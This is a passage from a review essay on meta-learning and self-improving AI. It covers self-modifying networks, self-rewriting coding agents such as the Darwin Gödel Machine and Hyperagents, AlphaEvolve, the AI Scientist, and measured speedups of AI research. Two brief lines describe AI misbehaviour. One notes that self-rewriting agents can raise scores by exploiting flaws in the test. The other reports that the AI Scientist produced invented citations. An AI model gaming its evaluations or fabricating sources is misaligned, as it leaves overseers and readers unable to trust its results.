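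Irie and colleagues compared this network with DeltaNet, in which a fixed set of weights determines how a second set changes. After seeing one photograph from each of five unfamiliar classes, both networks classified 47.0% of new photographs correctly. With five photographs per class, DeltaNet was slightly ahead, at 62.7% to 61.4%. When the images switched from handwritten characters to photographs partway through a sequence, the self-modifying network classified 53.3% of the photographs correctly and DeltaNet 50.4%. A network that can change how it adapts therefore seems to have an advantage mainly when the task changes.

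*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes Hope, a larger self-modifying language model built at Google. Hope contains small networks that keep changing as it processes text and that generate their own training targets. With 1.3 billion parameters, it averaged 58.0% on a set of language and reasoning tests, compared with 56.8% for Titans, the design it builds on, and 53.4% for a transformer. Stopping one of the small networks from changing after training lowered the reasoning score from 58.1% to 55.1%. The transformer was still much better at some tests of recalling details from a text, scoring 67.3% on one where Hope scored 41.9%.

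A conventional optimizer still sets these networks' starting weights, so they don't avoid the regress. *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* (Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2022) showed that self-reference adds no new abilities in principle when an outer optimizer sets those weights. A large enough ordinary network with a memory could store the self-modifying network's weights there and change them in the same way. In-context learners can therefore represent the same kinds of self-improvement, although one design may be easier to train than the other.

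### Selection without an outer optimizer

Kirsch and Schmidhuber then removed the outer optimizer, so only the networks themselves change weights. This makes self-reference necessary, because any weight that a network can't change would keep its random starting value. Their method, fitness monotonic execution, starts with a single random network, lets it modify itself for 1,000 steps, and adds the modified version to a pool. It then picks a version from the pool, favouring those that earn more reward, and repeats the process.

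The first test was a choice between two slot machines, one of which always paid out. After about 40 rounds, the method found a network that always chose the right machine. A hill climber, which adds random noise to the weights and keeps the best result, did equally well. On a pole-balancing task, the self-modifying networks improved faster than the hill climber. Kirsch and Schmidhuber take this as a sign that the method had also selected for good ways of self-modifying. When they swapped the two slot machines at random intervals, networks that received their rewards as input learned to switch. These are tiny problems, and even the best network balanced the pole for only about 100 steps.

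Kirsch and Schmidhuber leave open whether their method is itself a minimal meta-optimizer. Its top level is a fixed rule that better networks run more often, and people designed the network's architecture. The regress of meta-levels stops at that rule because it is so simple that it may not need improving.

How many levels can such simple selection improve? Lu, Towers and Foerster (2023), in *Arbitrary Order Meta-Learning with Simple Population-Based Evolution*, studied this by extending Frans and Witkowski's simulated world, in which X set a genome's fitness and R the size of its mutations. In the new version, a genome is a list of numbers x⁰, x¹, …, xⁿ. Only x⁰ counts as fitness. In each generation, every number except the last increases by the number above it, plus random noise:

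$$x^{i}_{t+1} = x^{i}_t + x^{i+1}_t + \text{noise}$$

So x¹ is the speed at which x⁰ rises, x² is the speed at which x¹ rises, and so on. The last number changes only through noise. Only the fittest genomes survive.

Lu and colleagues proved that selection favours higher values of every number in the list, as long as more than one genome survives each generation. The proof compares two identical populations with the same random mutations, except that one genome in the second has a higher xⁿ. This makes no difference to fitness until n generations later, when all of that genome's descendants become fitter by the same amount and their rivals don't. The change never reduces the number of descendants, and with some sets of mutations it increases it, so the genome has more descendants on average. If only one genome survives each generation, the whole population soon descends from the same ancestor,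 and any advantage from x² or above arrives too late to affect which lineage survives.

In simulations with 2,048 genomes and two survivors per generation, fitness grew roughly as time raised to the power of the number of meta-parameters. When Lu and colleagues made the last meta-parameter increase by its own value, fitness grew exponentially. With a single survivor, adding levels made little difference. The proof shows that selection favours the higher levels, but not how strongly. It assumes that fitness has no upper limit and that every level directly drives the one below.

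### How fast a stack of levels can grow

A simple calculation explains these growth rates. Ignore the noise, let change be continuous, start every number at 1 and keep the top one constant. With one level above the base, the base grows as 1 + t. With two levels it grows as 1 + t + t²/2, and with k levels the largest term is t^k/k!. A quantity that sets its own growth rate follows a different equation:

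$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = e^t = 1 + t + \frac{t^2}{2} + \frac{t^3}{6} + \dots$$

The series never ends, so one self-referential quantity grows as fast as the base of an infinitely tall stack.

| Levels above the base | t = 5 | t = 10 | t = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 11 | 21 |
| 2 | 18.5 | 61 | 221 |
| 3 | 39 | 228 | 1,554 |
| Self-referential | 148 | 22,026 | 485 million |

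With a fixed number of levels k, the relative growth rate falls over time. After a long time t, it is about k/t per unit of time, so with three levels it is roughly 3% at t = 100. In economic models where the rate of discovery is proportional to A^ε, two levels correspond to ε = 1/2, three to ε = 2/3 and k to ε = (k − 1)/k. No finite number of levels reaches ε = 1, where growth is exponential, or the higher values at which the relative growth rate rises by itself.

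### Diminishing returns

The calculation assumes that every level keeps driving the one below at full strength. Suppose instead that each level multiplies learning speed once, and that each extra gain is half the previous one:

$$2 \times 1.5 \times 1.25 \times 1.125 \times \dots \approx 4.77$$

Four levels make learning 4.22 times as fast and ten make it 4.76 times as fast, and even an endless stack would make it less than five times as fast. If the gains shrink more slowly, as 100%, 50%, 33%, 25% and so on, then n levels multiply the speed by n + 1, without limit. But four levels then give a factor of 5, which is not far from 4.22, so an experiment with only a few levels could easily fail to tell the two patterns apart.

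Gains may be weaker at higher levels partly because feedback reaches them later and with more noise. In Lu and colleagues' world, suppose the noise added to each number has a standard deviation of 1. Raising x¹ by 1 raises fitness by 1 after one generation, when noise has typically shifted fitness by about 1 as well. Raising x² by 1 takes two generations to have the same effect, and by then the typical shift from noise is 1.7. For x³, it takes three generations and the shift is 3. The benefit keeps growing after that, but only if the lineage survives long enough to receive it.

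Detecting such small advantages requires a large population. In Frans and Witkowski's example, the numbers of two genomes should fall by 7% and 10%. With ten copies of each, both fall to nine and the difference disappears, but with 10,000 copies it remains. Designed outer loops have a similar problem. If every level needs 100 results from the level below to judge one change, level 3 can judge only one change per million runs of the learner.

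The task can also limit the gain. In the coin example, (h + 1)/(n + 2) is already the best possible prediction. A higher level could help a system find that formula sooner, but it couldn't improve on its predictions.

Lu and colleagues measured the effect of adding levels on a forecasting task, where a genome was fitter the closer x⁰ was to the value of a changing function. They ran 16,384 genomes for 4,096 generations, with 1,024 survivors each time. These were the average errors:

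| Function | 1 level above x⁰ | 2 levels | 3 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0.00037 | 0.0094 | 0.050 |
| t² | 7.5 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| sin(t) | 0.0010 | 0.00094 | 0.012 |
| sin(t sin(t)) | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

A straight line rises at a constant speed, which x¹ can store. Higher levels add nothing useful, and their mutations probably disturb the forecast, which would explain why the error with three levels was 135 times the error with one. For t², whose speed rises steadily, the second level cut the error by 90% and the third by only 27%. The last function changes speed in a more complicated way, and every level helped, with returns diminishing fairly slowly. Its error was 2.4 with no level above x⁰, and the first level reduced it by a factor of 3.6, the second by 2.2 and the third by 1.9.

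Behrouz and colleagues tested language models with one, two and three extra levels of memory. Each model learned to translate Manchu and Kalamang from material in its input, one language after the other. A model without extra levels lost most of what it had learned. Each added level helped, and the model with three did almost as well as one that had learned the languages separately. However, these levels are blocks of weights that update at different speeds, so the benefit may come from better memory rather than from learning how to learn at a higher level.

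Chandra, Meijer and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Descent*, built a stack that fits the idea of meta-levels more closely. Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights, a second copy adjusts the first one's step size, a third adjusts the second one's, and so on. Each step size goes up if the last two gradients point in similar directions and down if they point in opposite ones. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, using a single pass through the data. Starting from a step size of 0.01, plain gradient descent reached 77.5% accuracy, and adding one level raised this to 88.4%. Plain gradient descent reached 88.8% when its step size was fixed at 0.145, the value the extra level had ended on. The extra level therefore removed the need to find a good step size by hand, but it did not produce a better network than a good fixed step size did.

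Taller stacks depended less on the starting step size. Each added level made the stack about ten times less sensitive to a value that was too small, until the benefit flattened out after five or six levels. No stack worked well when the starting value was above 100. In one comparison, the choice of optimizer mattered more than the number of levels. Adam alone reached 91.1%. Adding two levels of gradient descent above it raised this to 92.7%, while adding a single level of Adam raised it to 94.4%.

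## Agents that rewrite their own code

Early self-modifying systems had to search among low-level instructions or raw weights. As Ren, Chen and colleagues explain in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), language models have made the search much easier because a system can now describe a change in ordinary language and write the code for it. An agent built on a language model consists of the model and a scaffold, the surrounding program that includes its prompts, tools, memory and control logic. Agents that rewrite themselves have mostly changed the scaffold, because this is quicker than retraining the model and easier to undo.

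*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier systems. In the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), one program generates others, and the system updates that program according to how good those programs are. In Clune's Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), the program that designs the agents stays fixed. Neither system ensures that getting better at the task also makes it better at improving itself.

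Zhang and Hu's group dealt with this by choosing coding as the task. Editing its own program is itself a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at improving itself. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which appeared at about the same time, relies on the same idea. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that SICA's score on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53%.

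### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. It started with one very simple agent, made of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing whole files. Each iteration goes like this:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few children.
2. In response to a fixed, hand-written prompt, a language model studies the logs of the parent's tests and proposes one improvement.
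3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make that improvement.
4. The system tests the new agent on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

The language model stayed frozen, so all the gains came from using the same model better. After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of a set of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, up from 20.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which has tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agent had scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, so some of its apparent gain did not carry over. The SWE-bench score also comes from tasks used during the search, so it too may be a little too high.

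Some of the changes gave the agent better tools, such as ones for viewing a file by line numbers and for replacing one piece of text instead of the whole file. Others changed how the agent worked, so that it made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose the best, which presumably takes more computation per task.

The new scaffold also helped other models. On 200 SWE-bench tasks, it raised the share solved from 19.0% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 23.0% to 33.0% with o3-mini. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as high as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. But the agent evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the original agent.

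The archive matters because a change that lowers the score may still lead to better agents later. The best SWE-bench agent descended from two agents that had scored worse than their parents. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so that each agent had to build on the latest version, one bad edit could hold back every later agent. When they kept the archive but had the original agent make all the edits, progress was good at first and then tapered off. The second result suggests that the evolved agents were better at improving agents as well as at coding, which would be a modest form of compounding. However, the comparison measured progress per iteration rather than per unit of computation, and a single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

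### Judging an agent by its descendants

An agent with a high score doesn't necessarily produce good descendants. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the scores that guided the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA predicted an agent's long-term potential for improvement. The correlations were only 0.27 to 0.44.

Their own measure takes in an agent's whole clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. If the members of agent a's clade have passed n_success tests and failed n_failure in total, then the estimate is

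$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a) = \frac{n_{\text{success}}}{n_{\text{success}} + n_{\text{failure}}}$$

CMP stands for clade metaproductivity. Suppose two agents and their children have each taken 10 tests. Agent A passed 6, and its two children passed 2 and 3. Agent B passed only 4, but its children passed 6 and 7. A is the better parent by the agents' own scores, but B is better by the clade measure, which pools each agent's results with its children's. A gets 11/30, or 0.37, and B gets 17/30, or 0.57. Selection worked similarly in the *Pseudomonas* experiment, where a lineage lasted only if its descendants could make the next switch.

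The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses this estimate to decide which agent to modify next. It draws a random number for each agent from a distribution centred near the agent's estimate and picks the agent with the highest number. The distribution is wide when the agent's clade has taken few tests, so agents from little-tested clades are still sometimes picked. The system also tests agents one task at a time and can stop testing a new agent that keeps failing, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine gives every new agent a whole batch of tests.

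The clade measure had a correlation with long-term improvement of 0.63 on one benchmark and 0.78 on the other. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the best agent scored 56.67% and the better of the two older methods scored 53.33%, a difference of only two tasks, but the search used 2.38 times fewer CPU-hours. This reduction is a one-off gain from a better hand-designed rule for choosing parents.

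Wang and colleagues also proved that a system with access to the true value of CMP could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. Their proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, that every modification uses the same share of the budget and that searching for proofs uses none of it. The real system can only estimate CMP from the descendants produced so far. A new agent has no descendants, so its estimate is its own score.

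Both machines base each edit on a single failed attempt. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also lets the agent compare its attempts at two different tasks, or compare its attempt with one by an agent from another lineage. If an agent fails two tasks in the same way, the cause is more likely to be a general weakness than a quirk of one task. With the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, changes to the scaffold alone raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%.

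Liu and colleagues analyse their method with a simple model, which also shows why a score can be misleading as a measure of compounding. In the model, an agent has L components, of which d are faulty, and each task needs k components that all work. The chance of solving a task is then

$$P = \left(\frac{L-d}{L}\right)^k$$

An agent with 20 components, four of them faulty, solves 51% of tasks if each task needs three components. Repairing the faults one at a time raises this to 61%, 73%, 86% and then 100%. Each repair adds more than the last, even if repairs never get easier to make, so an accelerating score on a benchmark like this would not prove that the agent was getting better at improving itself.

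### Hyperagents

The idea behind the Darwin Gödel Machine works only for coding, because an agent that gets better at writing poetry doesn't get better at editing its own program. The hand-written prompt in step 2 is also specific to coding, and the agent can't change it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tried to remove both limits in *Hyperagents* (March 2026, revised November).

A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent does the task, and the meta agent, or improver, modifies the program. The improver can also modify itself, since it is part of the program. The first improver had the same kind of tools as the first Darwin Gödel Machine agent, and its main instruction was to modify any part of the code. The improver could also read earlier test results and the number of iterations left. The first task agent just passed the task to a language model and returned the answer.

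The search still uses an archive, and picks parents with probabilities proportional to

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-\alpha_{\text{mid}})}} \cdot \frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

where α_i is the agent's score, α_mid is the average of the top three scores and n_i is the number of working children the agent already has. If α_mid is 0.6, an agent that scores 0.6 has a weight of 0.5 when it has no children and 0.1 when it has four. An agent that scores 0.4 and has no children has a weight of 0.12, so the system picks it slightly more often than the stronger agent with four.

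Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times and reported the median. Over 80 iterations, the score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 0.084 to 0.267. This is similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's result, although the improver was not designed for coding.

They then ran 100 iterations on two other tasks at once. One was to predict whether a machine-learning conference had accepted or rejected a paper. The other was to write reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour while it learns. During the search, the agents wrote rewards for walking forward. In the final test, they had to write one for raising the robot's body as high as possible. These were the test scores:

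| Method | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with the first improver kept fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Existing hand-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

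The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 overstates the improvement in paper review. The initial agent scored 0.0 because its answers were in the wrong format, not because the language model had no ability to judge papers. In one run, an agent that accepted 99% of papers was right 49% of the time, so an agent that formatted its answers correctly but couldn't tell good papers from bad would score about 0.5. The gain from better judgement was therefore probably closer to 0.2 than to 0.7.

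In the robot task, a reward for height alone makes the robot stand as tall as it can. The hyperagents almost always found rewards that made it jump, which requires it to crouch first. The hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine often found rewards that only made the robot stand. Its median scores were lower than the hyperagents' on both tasks, but the differences were not statistically significant. The hyperagents therefore did at least about as well, without people having to adapt them to the tasks.

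The improvers changed a lot in these runs. Some started recording each generation's scores and keeping notes on what had worked. In one run, the improver noted that the agent from generation 55 was 63% accurate but rejected too many papers, and that the agent from generation 64 was more balanced but slightly less accurate. A later agent, meant to improve on these, accepted 94% of papers, and accuracy fell to 52%. The improver noted that it had overcorrected and wrote stricter criteria for acceptance. Other improvers made big changes while many iterations remained and smaller ones towards the end.

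### Testing the improver on a new task

To find out whether the improvers had become better at improving, Zhang and Zhao's group needed to measure this separately from performance on the task. Their metric, improvement@k, keeps one improver M fixed and lets it produce up to k new task agents, starting from a task agent A. It then measures how much better the best of them is:

$$\text{imp@}k = \max_{A' \in \{A^1,\dots,A^k\}} \text{score}(A') - \text{score}(A)$$

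In practice, they picked the best agent on one set of examples and measured its gain on another.

The new task was grading solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad as correct, almost correct, partly correct or incorrect. From each of the five runs on papers and robots, they took one hyperagent. They chose it by how much its descendants had improved on it, with less credit for distant descendants, a criterion similar in spirit to clade metaproductivity. Each improver then had 50 iterations:

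| What they transferred | Median gain | Gains in the five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 |
| Improver only | 0.620 | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 |

The transferred improvers did far better than the initial improver on a task they had never worked on, and almost all of the benefit came from the improver rather than the task agent. Improvers from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine showed no gain on that task. The transfer result is the paper's best evidence that an outer loop can learn something general about improving programs.

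The size of the gain is harder to interpret. The initial grader also scored 0.0 because of its output format, so part of the 0.630 came from fixing that. The first improver was a very weak baseline, since in most runs it failed to produce a grader that scored above zero within 50 iterations. A fairer test of how much the learned improvers add would start from a task agent that already answers in the right format and compare them with an improver written by a competent engineer.

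### Testing for compounding

The transfer test kept the improvers fixed. In a further test, Zhang and Zhao's group let them keep changing themselves and compared 200 iterations of mathematics grading starting from a transferred hyperagent with 200 starting from the initial one. If gains compound, the transferred hyperagent should use its head start to get further ahead. It finished with a median score of 0.640, against 0.610 for the initial agent, but the difference was not significant.

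After 200 iterations, the head start had almost disappeared. The initial improver could barely produce a working grader in 50 iterations when it was fixed, but it nearly caught up once it could change itself. Transfer did speed up early progress, which is useful if iterations are expensive. The paper suggests that a small lead could still be meaningful because gains may be harder to make at higher scores. This is possible, but the lead is three more correct grades out of 100.

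The experiment was too small to rule out compounding either. With only five pairs of runs, the paper's Wilcoxon signed-rank test can give a significant result only if all five pairs favour the same method. A better experiment would carry improvers through several tasks in a row and record the computation used in each round.

In another experiment, a transferred improver worked on ProofAutoGrader, a human-designed grader that already worked, which avoids the format problem. After 200 iterations, accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 0.561 to 0.601. The new version was much better at recognising almost correct and partly correct solutions, but slightly worse at recognising correct ones. The gain of four percentage points is useful, and is a more realistic guide to what the method can add to a good program than the rises from zero.

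The paper concludes that the results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement", and describes self-acceleration as a long-term motivation for the work.

### What the agents could not change

Hyperagents can rewrite much more of themselves than the Darwin Gödel Machine can, but several parts stayed outside their control:

- the language models
- the tasks and the way of scoring them
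- the number of iterations
- in the main experiments, the rule for picking parents

Agents that rewrite their own code can raise their scores by exploiting flaws in the test instead of getting better at the task, which is one reason to deny them access to the scoring system.

In a side experiment, the hyperagents could also rewrite the rule for picking parents, which at first picked them at random. In every run, they soon invented versions of a well-known method that gives a bonus to options tried less often. The average test score on papers and robots was 0.491, compared with 0.428 when the choice stayed random. The hand-designed rule scored 0.532, but none of these differences was significant. As with Muon and learned optimizers, the hand-designed version was still at least as good as the learned one.

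Progress also levelled off within a few hundred iterations. The paper suggests that the fixed tasks and scoring may be responsible. The frozen language model probably limits progress too, since a better scaffold can only use abilities the model already has. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) mentions the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which loosens one of these restrictions by evolving a reviewer together with the coding agent. The reviewer gives feedback before the full test, but the final scores still come from a fixed benchmark.

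A run of 100 iterations on tasks involving papers and robots used about 83.6 million tokens, 33 million to modify the agents and the rest to test them. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* tries to reduce the computation used for testing by scoring edits before running them. The hyperagent experiments compared methods by iterations, but an evolved improver may call the language model more times per iteration than the original. Some of its advantage could therefore come from extra computation, and nobody has yet compared the methods using equal amounts of computation.

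### An outside test

The closest thing to an independent test is *MetaShare* (Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), from the accounting firm PwC. It extended the hyperagent system with a shared memory of earlier modifications. Each entry describes a change, such as retrying when an answer is in the wrong format, and how much it raised or lowered the score. Before each new edit, the improver receives up to five changes that worked and up to five that failed in other branches of the archive. Several copies of the improver then propose edits, and the system picks one that passes some basic checks.

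Bhutani and colleagues ran their own version of the original system five times on Polyglot, where it scored 0.28 and MetaShare scored 0.34. The 0.28 is close to the 0.267 in the hyperagent paper, although Bhutani's team used a newer model for the improver. On a new task, judging risks in companies' financial reports, the original system scored 0.45 and MetaShare 0.55. For the tasks involving papers, robots and mathematics, they took the original system's scores from the hyperagent paper instead of running it again.

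MetaShare found its best agents in 1.7 to 2.9 times fewer iterations than the original system. This doesn't measure total compute, because each MetaShare iteration involves several proposed edits instead of one. People designed the shared memory, so the speedup isn't an example of compounding either. Some hyperagents had already started keeping notes on failures, but only for their own lineage.

MetaShare's results on mathematics grading add a little evidence on compounding. MetaShare reached 0.64 when it started from the initial agent and 0.70 when it started from a transferred one. The gap is twice as large as in the original test, but it is only six grades out of 100, with five runs for each starting point.

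## AI systems doing AI research

The companies that train language models now use each generation of models to help design, code and test the next. This loop changes the language model itself, which the agents that rewrote their own code could not do. Of the nested loops, it probably matters most for the speed of AI progress, because it works on frontier models directly.

AI research done by language models is quite unlike classical meta-learning. VeLO's outer loop started with no information about optimization and learned only from the scores of its inner runs. A language model has already been trained on the research literature, so it needs far fewer trials. But when a language model acts as the outer loop, it has no single score to optimize. People still choose many of the goals, including which problems to work on and what counts as progress.

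### AlphaEvolve

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the Google DeepMind system that has the clearest record of speeding up the training of its own successors. It works as follows:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which is code that runs a program and scores it.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier programs from its database and puts them in a prompt, along with their scores.
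3. Gemini models propose edits. A small, fast model supplies many ideas and a larger one supplies fewer but better ones.
4. The evaluator scores the new programs. The promising ones enter the database, which also preserves variety.

AlphaEvolve improved the code that multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training. This code splits each matrix into tiles that suit the chip, and engineers had written the rules for choosing the tiles. AlphaEvolve's rules made these operations 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The work took days instead of the months engineers would have needed. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average.

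Running the matrix operations 23% faster cut the time they took by about 19%. Since this shortened the whole training run by 1%, the operations took up only about 5% of it, and even making them infinitely fast would have saved no more than that. If every generation of Gemini cut the next one's training time by 1%, halving it would take 69 generations. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say that each cycle of the loop takes months.

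AlphaEvolve also depends on its evaluator. Speed is easy to measure automatically, but few people could write a program that scores whether a new research direction is promising. Tests by Gideoni and colleagues suggest that much of AlphaEvolve's success may come from the language model and the people who set up the problem, rather than from the evolutionary search.

### The AI Scientist

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, published in *Nature* in 2026 by Chris Lu, Cong Lu, Robert Lange and colleagues, describes a system that takes on more of the researcher's job. The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI built with academic researchers, including Clune, proposes ideas, searches the literature to see whether they are new, writes and runs the experiments, and writes a paper. In the more open-ended version, the experiments form a tree. The system tries several variants of the code, drops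 the ones that fail and builds on the best. It starts with a first working test, then moves on to tuning, the main experiments and ablations.

The team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent. The reviewers knew that some submissions might come from AI but not which ones. One paper, which reported that a method for making networks combine familiar concepts in new ways had not worked, scored 6, 7 and 6. This was high enough for acceptance, but the team withdrew it as agreed beforehand. People had picked the three papers from a larger number. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. The system also produced naive ideas, faulty code and invented citations.

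The team also built an automated reviewer, which predicted conference decisions about as well as human reviewers do. It gave higher scores to papers written by newer language models, although this means that language models both wrote and judged the papers. The AI Scientist automated a research process, but its papers did not improve the language model that wrote them.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

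If AI is speeding up AI research, the effect should eventually show in the models. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published a long-run measure of this that companies usually keep secret. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that AI progress comes largely from training better predictors of text, and that developers should track how good the predictors are.

The measure is log-perplexity, which is the next-token loss described earlier, averaged over the tokens of a text that the model has not seen. It uses natural logarithms, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, so a log-perplexity of L means that the typical probability of a correct token is e^(−L). These are the values that overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists, with the probabilities worked out:

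| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the newer rate and more than three years at the older one. METR has since given a range of four to ten times for the speedup, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet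 mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

An acceleration is surprising because scaling laws predict diminishing gains. Under these laws, the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks by a fixed percentage each time compute grows by a fixed factor. If that part starts at 0.5 and shrinks by 10% a year, it falls by 0.050 in the first year, 0.045 in the second and 0.041 in the third. The yearly drop can grow only if compute grows faster than before or something else improves.

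### Why the loss fell faster

More compute is the simplest possible explanation. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute, but OpenAI did not publish that data, so outsiders cannot tell whether the improvement came from a bigger run or a better method. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and scaled up in several steps. The curve fits this account. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, it hardly moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The sevenfold ratio is therefore large partly because the earlier rate was low.

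Human ideas may have taken effect all at once for the same reason. gw points out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. If the company could not use its researchers' ideas until it fixed its large runs, the effects of those ideas would all have appeared around the time of METR's break.

Changes in data could also lower the loss. OpenAI measured it on a small sample of its own code, so a training mix with more code would help on this test without improving the model as much at everything else. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens, and reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

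There is some evidence that AI systems have found research ideas. The Chinese site 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026) reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, contributed to insights about pretraining. It adds that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours without help in October, up from 23% in March. But Pachocki wrote that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably happen as soon as 2027, so he probably doesn't think AI-found ideas account for most of the drop in 2026.

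Anthropic's loss curve, which its chief scientist published on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), offers a limited comparison. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had never gone flat. Both companies use AI agents heavily, so an effect of AI should appear at both. The part of the break that appears only at OpenAI is more likely to come from its delayed scale-up. However, the curves use different data, so subtracting one from the other would not show how large that part is.

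Loss also fails to capture much of the progress. Kaplan explains that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, still rise about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier. The reverse also happens. Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own index has a break matching OpenAI's. METR tentatively suggests that benchmark scores and loss can move separately because models also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as chains of reasoning.

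### Measured speedups

The most thorough measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had eleven weeks of access to internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main figure behind this conclusion is that Anthropic's version of the ECI grew 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

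The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analyses of the benchmarks, and is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively puts AI's share of the current acceleration at 80%. If the rate doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. With the all-developer figure of 1.4, the same share gives about 1.3.

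Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company had also given a lower estimate publicly in August, saying that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while one indicator in the private version of the same report implied a factor of 1.97, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

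Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is crossed when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company has already crossed it.

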